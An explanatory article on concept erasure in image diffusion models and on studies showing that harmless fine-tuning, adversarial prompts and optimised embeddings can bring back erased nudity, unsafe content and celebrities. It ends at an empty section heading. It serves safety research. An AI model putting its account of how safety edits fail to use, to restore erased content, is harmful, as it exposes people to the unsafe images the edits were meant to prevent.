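# Fine-tuning that undoes safety measures in image generators, and whether separate safety adapters prevent it

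## How image generators are made safe and how they are fine-tuned

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography, violence and the work of living artists. A trained model can therefore produce such content, sometimes when the prompt does not ask for it. The best-known openly released family is Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and most research on removing unwanted content uses one of its versions.

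Early safeguards filtered a model's outputs or its training data rather than editing its trained weights. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter that replaced unsafe images with a black image, but anyone who has the code can switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained again, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours and only partly solved the problem. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

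They proposed instead to change the weights of a finished model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content. This is called concept erasure, or unlearning in many papers. The model before erasure is the base model, with weights W0, and the model after it is a safety-tuned model. Users and companies often fine-tune the safety-tuned model further on their own pictures, and the erased content can return even when those pictures are harmless. This effect is called re-emergence.

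### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder can turn a latent back into pixels. The diffusion model works only on latents, which saves a great deal of computation.

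In training, the developer takes the latent of a real image and mixes in random Gaussian noise ε. A step number t sets how much noise goes in, and the result is a noisy latent zₜ. A network (in Stable Diffusion, a type called a U-Net) receives zₜ, t and the prompt c, and returns an estimate of the noise, ε̂(zₜ, c, t). Training lowers the average squared error of that estimate:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, c, t)‖²

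Here E is the average over images, noise samples and steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise at each step, and decodes the result. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same loss on new pictures. This loss has no safety term, so the user's training objective does not include preserving an earlier erasure.

A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), which enter the image generator through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, the half-finished image supplies "queries", while two matrices, Wₖ and Wᵥ, turn each text vector into a "key" and a "value". The match between a query and a key determines how much a patch of the image draws on a token, and the value carries what that token contributes. Because Wₖ and Wᵥ link words to visual content, several erasure methods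 change only these two matrices.

Generation also relies on a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the developer drops the prompt at random, so that the one network learns to predict noise both with the prompt and without it (written ∅). At generation time the program takes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t) + α [ε̂(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t)]

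When α is above 1, the image moves further towards the prompt than it would with the plain prediction, but the results are less varied. The bracketed difference acts as a direction towards "more of c", and the first erasure method below in effect moves the opposite way.

### Full fine-tuning, DreamBooth and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. DreamBooth is a method for doing this with very few pictures. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) captioned three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, with a rare string of letters followed by the word "dog". They then trained all layers for about 1,000 steps, which took about five minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

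Training on so few images can cause language drift, in which the model gradually loses the ability to draw other dogs. A second loss term was added to counter this. Before training starts, the frozen model generates about 1,000 ordinary dog pictures, which are then used in fine-tuning alongside the photographs. The term protects only the class of the new subject, so it does not directly protect an erasure.

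LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and users of image models took it up widely. The user freezes a weight matrix W0 and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 16, B and A together hold 24,576 numbers, about 4% of the 589,824 in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the model the user was given. After training, the user can add BA to W0 so that generation is no slower, and can later subtract BA to recover W0.

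An erasure can also take the form of a LoRA adapter. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, report that three of the erasure methods below (ESD, SDD and MACE) work in LoRA form without loss of performance. The safety change is then stored in its own module, a safety adapter ΔS, and what the model learns from the user's fine-tuning can be stored in a second, a task adapter ΔF. To prevent re-emergence, they propose Modular LoRA, which trains ΔF with ΔS detached and then adds both when the model is used.

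### Four ways to erase a concept

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) is the method of Gandikota and colleagues. Their aim was to make an image less probable the better it fits the concept c, by dividing its probability under the base model by P(c|x) raised to a power η. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about noise predictions. If ε̂₀ is the prediction of the frozen base model, the new model should give, when the prompt is c,

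ε̂(zₜ, c, t) ← ε̂₀(zₜ, ∅, t) − η [ε̂₀(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂₀(zₜ, ∅, t)]

The term in brackets is the same as in the guidance formula, but it is now subtracted. At each training step, the model being trained generates a partly denoised image of the concept. The frozen model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the concept and once without it. The formula combines these two predictions into a target, and a squared-error loss moves the trained model's prediction towards it. A thousand steps are enough, and nobody has to collect unsafe images, because the examples come from what the base model has already learned about the concept.

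The effect depends heavily on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits removing an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and suppresses the concept whatever the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-u worked best at removing nudity on prompts that mostly do not mention it. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found ESD-x more effective. They generated 5,000 images from prompts consisting of a country's name and the word "body". The unedited model produced nudity in 74.18% of them, a strong setting of ESD-u in 43.30%, and ESD-x at the same strength in 14.32%. The prompts may well explain the disagreement, because the word "body" affects the image through the cross-attention layers, which ESD-x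 retrains.

Their own method, SDD (safe self-distillation), has a milder target. ESD pushes the prediction for the concept past neutral, to the far side. SDD asks only that it equal the prediction for an empty prompt:

L = ‖ε̂(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t)‖²

Training holds the second term fixed and updates only the cross-attention layers. The final model uses a running average of the weights during training, which preserves image quality better than the last set of weights does. On the "body" prompts, SDD reduced nudity to 1.68%. The figure was 12.62% when SDD erased twenty harmful concepts together. SDD can also remove too much. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) left it out of one test in *Unstable Unlearning* because erasing self-harm, hate, violence and harassment had damaged the model's ability to generate any images at all.

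UCE (unified concept editing) needs no gradient training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that Wₖ and Wᵥ are plain linear maps. For each text vector c to erase they choose a replacement c′, for instance "art" for an artist's name, or the empty prompt for "nudity". They also list vectors p whose output should stay as it was. The new matrix W is the one that minimises

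Σ ‖Wc − W0c′‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W0p‖²

where W0 is the old key or value matrix. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = (Σ W0c′cᵀ + Σ W0ppᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

Solving it takes less than a minute. The rest of the network does not change, including whatever it has learned about how the concept looks.

MACE (mass concept erasure) combines this kind of edit with training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, observed that the text encoder spreads information about a phrase into the words around it, so a model can still draw a puppy from those words after someone replaces the word "puppy". Their first step is therefore a closed-form edit that removes this information from the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, the other words get the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky" instead.

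The method then trains one LoRA adapter for each concept. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates eight pictures of the concept, a segmentation tool marks where it appears in them, and training reduces the attention from those regions to the concept's name. Training focuses on the later steps of generation because the early steps determine only a general outline, and changing them to erase Paul Walker would also disturb images of every other celebrity called Paul.

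The last step merges the adapters. Combining them in a simple weighted sum made them interfere with one another and weakened the erasure. Part of the weakening may have come from the requirement that the weights add up to one, which shrinks each adapter's contribution as more are added. Lu and colleagues instead solve for a single matrix that reproduces each adapter's output on its own concept, and with this method they erased up to 100 concepts at once.

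Three other methods recur in the experiments on re-emergence. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, EraseDiff treats erasure as a two-level optimisation problem, while SalUn and SHS find the parameters that most influence the concept and then retrain them.

### Prompts, detectors and quality scores

Testing a safety-tuned model requires prompts likely to draw out the erased content. The usual set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). It contains 4,703 prompts by real users across seven categories of inappropriate content. Only 1.5% of them have toxic wording, so a poor score comes mostly from prompts that look innocent. *Six-CD* (2024) provides a benchmark for comparing concept removal methods, and *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) provides a way to rewrite prompts so that they recover a concept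 supposedly removed from a model.

Detection software then checks the images, and the flagged rate is the percentage it marks as unsafe. NudeNet checks for exposed body parts, and Q16 checks for inappropriate content in general. LLaVA-Guard, a newer model that handles both images and text, rates images against named categories of unsafe content.

NudeNet figures are hard to interpret without the confidence threshold and the list of body parts counted, and papers differ on both. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and counts buttocks, female breasts and female genitalia. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses the same threshold but counts nine labels, including feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts four labels at a threshold of 0.7, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance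 for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 because of false positives.

The choice of which labels to count can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) gives NudeNet counts on I2P for each body part. The unedited model had 1,042 detections, including 485 of armpits. After UCE the total was 646, an apparent reduction of 38%. But detections for the three labels that *Erased but Recoverable* counts rose from 302 to 335.

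False positives are a separate problem. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 flagged 19.5% and 30.5% of the images from two attacks, while a stricter test found no recognisable anatomy in either set. The stricter test missed four of nineteen true cases in a check set, but that miss rate is too low to explain the gap. *TEA* (2026) compares detectors on the same images from the newer model FLUX.1-dev. With one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images and LLaVA-Guard flagged 11.50%. Some of that difference may come from the detectors' different thresholds for severity. *TEA* also suggests that FLUX's higher resolution and realistic skin may trigger a body-part detector more easily.

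Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, dropped Q16 as unreliable and combined NudeNet with LLaVA-Guard. They then had three people label 250 images. Against those labels, the combined detector wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. If those error rates held elsewhere, a model that produced nothing unsafe could still show a flagged rate near 10%. Comparing flagged rates before and after fine-tuning, with the same detector and prompts, is therefore safer than relying on a single rate. Even that comparison is uncertain, because fine-tuning changes the look of the images and may change how often the detector errs.

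Two scores track whether the model still draws well. CLIP is a network that maps images and texts into one space of vectors, and the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the vector of a picture and that of its prompt; higher is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two batches lie in their means μ and covariances Σ:

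FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

with r for real and g for generated; lower is better. UCE shows both at work. In the tests by Gandikota and colleagues, erasing 100 artists moved the CLIP score (here multiplied by 100) from 31.32 to 30.08 and FID from 14.49 to 15.09. At 500 artists the scores were 21.06 and 72.40, and the model was of little use. Neither score registers safety, so a model can lose its erasure while both stay good.

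### Which models the experiments use

In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) called the Stable Diffusion series the most widely adopted open-source model for making images from text. That ranking excludes closed commercial services and may not hold in late 2026. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) introduced SDXL, a later version in the series with a U-Net three times larger than its predecessors' and a second text encoder. Erasure papers from 2026 also cover Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece or scale by scale.

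Most experiments on erasure and fine-tuning still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, models from 2022. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 1.4 and 2.1, Alam and colleagues mainly used 1.5, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* still used 1.4 as its baseline in November 2026. Using the same old model makes results comparable across papers, but it is unclear how well they apply to newer models. Older models predict noise, while flow-matching models such as FLUX.1 predict a velocity (the direction in which to move the noisy latent), so *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) had to rewrite the ESD loss. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works with any design that has linear cross-attention projections, but MACE does not apply to autoregressive models.

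### Two kinds of user

The person who fine-tunes a safety-tuned model may or may not want the erased content back, and the two cases call for different defences. Alam and colleagues use the term "unintentional attacker" for a user or company that trains on strictly harmless data, unrelated to what the developer erased, and weakens the erasure without meaning to. Their example is someone fine-tuning a model with nudity erased on classical sculpture or beach photography. Kim and colleagues point out in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that companies that sell fine-tuning as a service are in the same position. These companies can screen customers' uploads for unsafe pictures, but screening doesn't prevent the problem when the uploads are harmless.

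A user who wants the erased content back can train the model on unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues cite work in which as few as 20 steps of such training largely restored the lost ability. If the base model is public, this user hardly needs to train at all, because they can download the original weights. Another user might choose innocent-looking pictures because they resemble the erased concept. Harmless fine-tuning, in the strict sense, excludes both users, because the data contain none of the erased content and the person doing the training does not want it back.

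## What happens when a safety-tuned model is fine-tuned on harmless images

How much erased content returns after harmless fine-tuning depends heavily on the erasure method and the content erased. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared seven erasure methods on four kinds of content. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (*The Illusion of Unlearning*, 2025) trained models on one new concept after another and recorded when the erased concept reappeared.

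### Seven erasure methods and four kinds of content

The 2024 version of *Unstable Unlearning* covered only MACE, applied to celebrities and objects. A 2025 revision added ESD, SDD, UCE, EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS, as well as a copyrighted character (Iron Man) and unsafe content. Suriyakumar and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The unsafe content includes hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, but not nudity, which the 2024 version left out because tests might produce sensitive images and had no agreed standards.

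Each time, the researchers erased a concept, measured how often the model still produced it, fine-tuned the model, and measured again. The fine-tuning pictures were of the same kind as the erased concept but never showed it. After erasing celebrities, the researchers trained on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse and George Takei. After erasing objects, they used five pictures each of things such as trout, bees and oak trees. After erasing Iron Man, they used other fictional characters, including Gandalf and SpongeBob. For unsafe content, they used I2P prompts for which the Q16 detector had flagged none of ten sample images.

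Training ran for 1,000 steps with a LoRA adapter, except for UCE. The researchers trained all the weights in that case because LoRA training had produced no re-emergence, so UCE's test was harder than the others.

For celebrities, the score is the share of images in which a recognition program's first guess is the erased person. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, this score rose from 0.144 to 0.950 after fine-tuning, which nearly cancelled the erasure. It rose from 0.042 to 0.391 under MACE, and only from 0.001 to 0.004 under UCE. Unsafe content could also return strongly, and its score rose from 0.317 to 0.876 under EraseDiff. Erased objects returned much less. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that MACE got worse on all four tasks, but their figures show no rise for objects.

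They repeated part of the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three methods. The table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Erased content | ESD | SDD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 0.291 → 0.929 | 0.804 → 0.934 | 0.002 → 0.004 |
| Iron Man | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.167 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Unsafe content | 0.155 → 0.780 | not tested | 0.652 → 0.715 |

A small rise after fine-tuning can mean either that the erasure held or that it never worked. UCE removed celebrities almost completely, and fine-tuning did not restore them. UCE's score on unsafe content also changed little, but mainly because the method had never worked there; the model still scored 0.652 before fine-tuning. SDD's score on celebrities changed little for the same reason. The ESD results are harder to explain. On the same model, fine-tuning undid ESD's erasure of celebrities but not of Iron Man,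 so a developer could not infer one result from the other.

Results for individual celebrities were also inconsistent. In the 2024 version, one set of images from a fine-tuned MACE model showed a partly restored Barack Obama and no trace of Melania Trump, but she reappeared in another, hand-picked example. The model still drew the celebrities it was meant to keep as well as before, so a user who checked only that it worked would notice nothing wrong.

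### How little training it takes, and what makes it worse

Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities, then varied the number of pictures and steps used in fine-tuning. Increasing either one increased the resurgence of the erased celebrities. Resurgence reached 16% after 1,000 steps on 50 pictures, and 12% after only 20 steps on all 250. Unless the training batches were large, 20 steps is less than one pass through the pictures. Although 12% is far from full recovery, it means that stopping early is not a dependable safeguard.

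Erasing more concepts at once can make re-emergence worse. The 2024 experiments used MACE to erase 1, 5, 10 or 100 celebrities, and re-emergence was most severe when the number was large. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of removing many concepts without losing quality elsewhere. The revised version shows the same pattern with ESD. UCE was an exception, and its erasure lasted at every number tested. With 100 celebrities erased, full fine-tuning moved UCE's score from 0.001 to 0.003.

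Two settings in MACE also affected how much of the erased concepts came back. The first is the concept the developer substitutes for the erased one. More generic and unrelated substitutes led to less re-emergence, and redirecting celebrities to objects almost eliminated it. The second is a penalty that keeps the edited weights close to the originals to protect unrelated concepts. Raising it increased the re-emergence of celebrities but made little difference for objects. Some of the fragility therefore comes from ordinary choices developers make to preserve image quality.

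### When the erased object appears without being requested

All the scores so far come from prompts that ask for the erased concept, but an erased concept can also appear when the user asks for something else. Suriyakumar and colleagues asked fine-tuned models for objects that had not been erased and checked whether an erased one appeared. They call its appearance incidental resurgence. In one example, they erased automobiles with MACE and fine-tuned the model, which then produced an automobile in response to "A photo of an airplane".

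Erased objects rarely reappeared after fine-tuning. The highest rate over 2,000 prompts was 0.77%, or about 15 images, for SDD with five objects erased. MACE reached 0.4%, and EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn produced no such cases. These rates may be a little high, because the researchers counted prompts where the erased object appeared only after fine-tuning and did not subtract those where it appeared only before. Some of the counted cases would occur by chance, since a classifier makes mistakes and a slightly altered model draws a slightly different picture.

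The experiment shows that the effect exists, but it tested only objects, the type of content that came back least. The rate could be higher for nudity or violence, and even a rate below 1% would matter to a service that produces millions of images.

### How unrelated the fine-tuning pictures were

*Unstable Unlearning* describes the fine-tuning images as "seemingly unrelated" to the erased concept, but the images in its experiments are random "in-domain" ones. A model with one celebrity erased trains on images of other celebrities, and a model with Iron Man erased trains on other characters from films and cartoons. These images still count as harmless, but they involve many of the same learned associations, such as the link between a famous name and a recognisable face.

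The fine-tuning captions also followed the same sentence patterns as the test prompts, with only the name changed. To test for Iron Man, the researchers used five prompts, including "A photo of [name]" and "An illustration of [name]". They captioned the fine-tuning pictures of other characters with the same five sentences. For objects, they used "a photo of the [object]" as both caption and test prompt.

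A toy version of the experiment in the same paper shows why closeness could matter. Each "picture" is a single number, the original data follow a bell curve centred on −2, and the concept to erase is the interval from −2 to −1. The researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on data with that interval removed, so the training data contained no examples of the concept. The model still gave the interval a small probability, which they attribute to diffusion models' tendency to learn smooth distributions. They then fine-tuned it on data from a second bell curve, centred on −1, with the same interval removed, and it produced more numbers inside the interval than before.

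But the second curve is centred on the edge of the gap, with data on both sides, and a smooth model will tend to fill a gap in the middle of its training data. Data centred on 10, for example, might not have had this effect. The overlap between the fine-tuning data and the erased concept is also central to the same researchers' mathematical analysis of a linear model.

The finding is still just as relevant to someone who fine-tunes a portrait generator on portraits, which is an ordinary thing to do, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a company trains on pictures of furniture.

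### Fine-tuning on one concept after another

To vary the distance from the erased concept, George and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o list ten other concepts for each erased one, in five levels of decreasing similarity. The list for "golf ball" starts with golf club, golf tee, driving range and miniature golf, continues with tennis ball, baseball glove and soccer ball, and ends with frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. The list for Van Gogh's style runs from expressive landscapes and Fauvism to Cubism and Surrealism.

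A different generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, drew 50 pictures for each concept. A picture of a golf club may well have a golf ball in it, so the researchers instructed the generator to leave golf balls out and used a classifier to discard any picture that still contained one. They then trained the safety-tuned model for eight passes over the first concept's pictures, eight over the second's, and so on through all ten, starting with the closest. (One sentence in the supplement implies the reverse order, but the rest of it puts the closest first.)

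*The Illusion of Unlearning* defines a "revival point" as the number of fine-tuning concepts after which the model meets two conditions. Its CLIP score on prompts for the erased concept must be within 0.02 of the original model's, and a classifier must find the erased concept in at least 30% of the test images. The table, drawn from that paper, gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found the erased concept before fine-tuning and after all ten concepts, with the revival point in brackets. Receler is an erasure method that inserts small trained modules into the network.

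| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.00 → 0.54 (4) | 0.18 → 1.00 (2) | 0.08 → 0.44 (5) | 0.24 → 0.73 (2) |
| SalUn | 0.00 → 0.46 (3) | – | 0.15 → 0.70 (1) | – |
| MACE | 0.00 → 0.15 (none) | 0.28 → 0.49 (9) | – | 0.16 → 0.70 (none) |
| UCE | 0.01 → 0.11 (none) | 0.00 → 0.05 (none) | 0.31 → 0.53 (erasure failed) | – |
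| Receler | 0.00 → 0.04 (none) | 0.00 → 0.22 (none) | 0.00 → 0.13 (none) | 0.00 → 0.61 (none) |

The pattern for ESD and UCE agrees with the other study. ESD reached a revival point for every concept in the table after fine-tuning on two to five concepts (100 to 250 pictures). UCE changed little on golf balls and dogs, but it had not properly erased Van Gogh's style before fine-tuning. CA and SPM had also failed to erase both golf balls and Van Gogh's style properly, so their high scores after fine-tuning are not evidence of re-emergence.

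After fine-tuning, the classifier found nudity in 70% of the MACE model's images, up from 16%, and in 61% of Receler's, up from none. Neither model has a revival point for nudity, but only because their CLIP scores stayed below the threshold. The classifier's figure is the better guide to safety, because the nudity prompts came from I2P, and an image can match an innocent-looking prompt badly and still show exactly what the developer wanted to prevent. By that measure, every method tested on nudity produced plenty of it after fine-tuning. However, the training concepts were chosen for their similarity to nudity, and the nearest ones may not have been very different from it.

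The effect of distant concepts is less clear. With golf balls erased by ESD, the classifier found them in 34% of images after fine-tuning on four concepts, 53% after seven and 54% after all ten. For SalUn the figures were 35%, 53% and 46%. If training followed the order of the published list, nearly all of the increase came from pictures of golf and other ball games, while frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards added little or nothing. In other cases, detection rose more over the last three concepts, from 17% to 49% with dogs erased by MACE and from 10% to 24% with Brad Pitt erased by UCE. Each model had already trained on the nearer concepts by then, so these runs can't separate the effect of distant pictures from the effect of longer training.

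In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) reran the golf ball and Van Gogh tests with the same kind of ten-stage sequence, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They say the earlier study found revival "across all examined methods", which is stronger than its figures support. Their own results are similarly mixed. After erasure with ESD-u, golf balls returned after the first 50 pictures and Van Gogh's style after six stages. With ESD-x, golf balls returned after four stages, but Van Gogh's style never did. Neither concept returned with Receler.

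The detailed results of the two studies differ considerably, however. With ESD-u, golf balls reappeared at the first stage in one study and at the fourth in the other. Even before fine-tuning, UCE left golf balls in 1% of images in the tests by George and colleagues and in 80% in the rerun. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE is sensitive to its settings and to the format of the text embeddings. Both studies give some support to the broad ranking, in which ESD-u is fragile and Receler is strong on objects and styles. The stage at which a concept reappears applies only to the set-up tested, and is not a general limit on how many images a model can safely be fine-tuned on.

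### The same effect in language models

Researchers first saw harmless fine-tuning compromise safety in language models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported it in 2023 in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They studied models trained to behave safely, which is somewhat different from erasing a concept. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later showed a similar weakness in language models trained to forget specific material. A model can appear to have forgotten the material and then recover its original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning.

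More recent research examines which harmless data undo safety measures. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models, similarity of sentence structure matters more than similarity of topic. If the same is true of image generators, the repeated captions in *Unstable Unlearning* may partly explain its large effects. Repeating the fine-tuning with the same pictures but differently worded captions would be an easy way to test this.

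*From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) examined image classifiers that had been trained to forget particular training examples. Their accuracy on those examples had fallen to around 50%, but fine-tuning on only the remaining data raised it to nearly 100%. The researchers then ran a control that would be hard to run on a large image generator. They gave the same fine-tuning to a classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten examples, and its accuracy on them stayed at 50%. The fine-tuning data therefore could not supply the recovered ability, which must have come from something left behind in the weights.

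In the toy diffusion model, by contrast, the concept appeared after fine-tuning even though the model had never been trained on it. Retraining Stable Diffusion without one concept would show which of the two it resembles, but such retraining is expensive, which is why erasure methods exist.

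## The view that erasure hides a concept without removing it

One explanation for why erased concepts re-emerge is that most erasure methods never remove them. These methods change how the model responds to prompts but leave its ability to draw the concepts largely intact. Later training can then bring a concept back by weakening that change, without teaching the model the concept again.

The design of erasure methods supports this view. UCE edits only the matrices that link words to visual content and leaves every other pre-trained weight unchanged. ESD trains for about a thousand steps, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from a dataset that *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) counts at 600 million images. According to *VisualErase*, erasure methods mostly redirect the text without specifying what the model should draw instead, and attacks that use no text have recovered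 erased concepts.

Research on language models led to a similar idea. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Further fine-tuning on a related task can quickly revive those abilities. The image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* behaved this way. *Erased but Recoverable* found that some attention heads in fine-tuned image generators still produce outputs close to those from before erasure.

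### Avoidance and removal

If a model that has had dogs erased produces a landscape when asked for a dog, that does not show whether it can still draw dogs, because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways the erasure may have worked. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model towards the concept, but the model may still be able to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but images of it have become improbable, so the model draws something close to it instead.

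By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a prompt c is proportional to P(x) · P(c|x). Avoidance changes P(c|x), which is how well the prompt fits the image, while removal lowers P(x) for images of the concept, whatever the prompt.

They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artists' styles. Besides UCE and the two forms of ESD, they included:

- gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept
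- Task Vector, which fine-tunes a model to draw the concept more often and then moves the weights the opposite way
- STEREO, which alternates a search for prompts that still work with further erasure
- RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit on embeddings that still produce the concept

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

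| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised embedding | Adversarial prompt | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
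| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The first test is whether some other input can still produce the concept. An optimised text embedding raised the rate at which the concept appeared from 4.4% to 71.2% for UCE, but left it at 0.6% for gradient ascent. This is strong evidence that the methods differ, but the 71.2% may overstate how much of the concept survived erasure. Textual inversion, the technique used to optimise the embedding, can also teach a model a new subject from a few pictures, so the embedding itself may supply some of the concept. Running the same test on a model trained without the concept would show how much, but the comparison did not include this control.

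The second test gives the model visual context. In one version, the model fills in a covered part of a picture of the concept. The classifier found the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, but its input included the uncovered part of the picture. CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone are more useful. They were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u did better here than gradient ascent, which does not fit a clean division between methods that avoid a concept and methods that remove it. Task Vector scored 25.9 and filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although it had resisted the optimised embeddings.

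In the other version, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 generation steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The early steps determine much of the outline, so the result comes partly from the unedited model. But every method got the same kind of start, and with ten unedited steps the concept appeared in 62.1% of UCE's pictures and 3.2% of those from gradient ascent. For STEREO, the rate rose from 3.2% with five unedited steps to 21.2% with ten.

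The third test adds extra random noise during generation so that the model produces a wider range of images. This test is the best evidence for the hiding view because it gives the erased model neither a picture of the concept nor a specially tuned input. The concept appeared in 30.7% of images for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u. The researchers ran the test several times and kept the image with the highest CLIP score for the concept, so these are not rates for typical images.

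Finally, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tracked how the model's images changed as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily towards one consistent replacement, as expected if the concept is being removed. The two forms of ESD produced varied images, much like those a model makes without a prompt. The researchers acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement, so this test is weaker than the others.

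The results suggest that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u work mainly by avoidance, while gradient ascent works mainly by removal. Task Vector and STEREO are closer to removal but failed some of the tests that use visual context, and the researchers also describe MACE as mixed. RECE resisted adversarial prompts fairly well but did poorly against optimised embeddings.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the network's internal activations before and after erasure, and tested whether restoring a few of the weakened signals brought the concept back. They tried six erasure methods on thirteen concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations were suitable for the test. The concept returned in 26 of 28 cases involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving styles or copyrighted material. Random signals of the same size rarely had any effect.

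These results probably overstate how much survives. The signals came from the original model, and they could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. The researchers also chose the better of two settings for each case after seeing the results. For cats erased with UCE, the detector's success rate was 76% in the main experiment but only 15% (7 of 48) when they fixed the settings in advance. Some images counted as successes showed cat fur but no cat. Shi and colleagues themselves leave open how much information about the concept remains after erasure.

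### The same prompt with different starting noise

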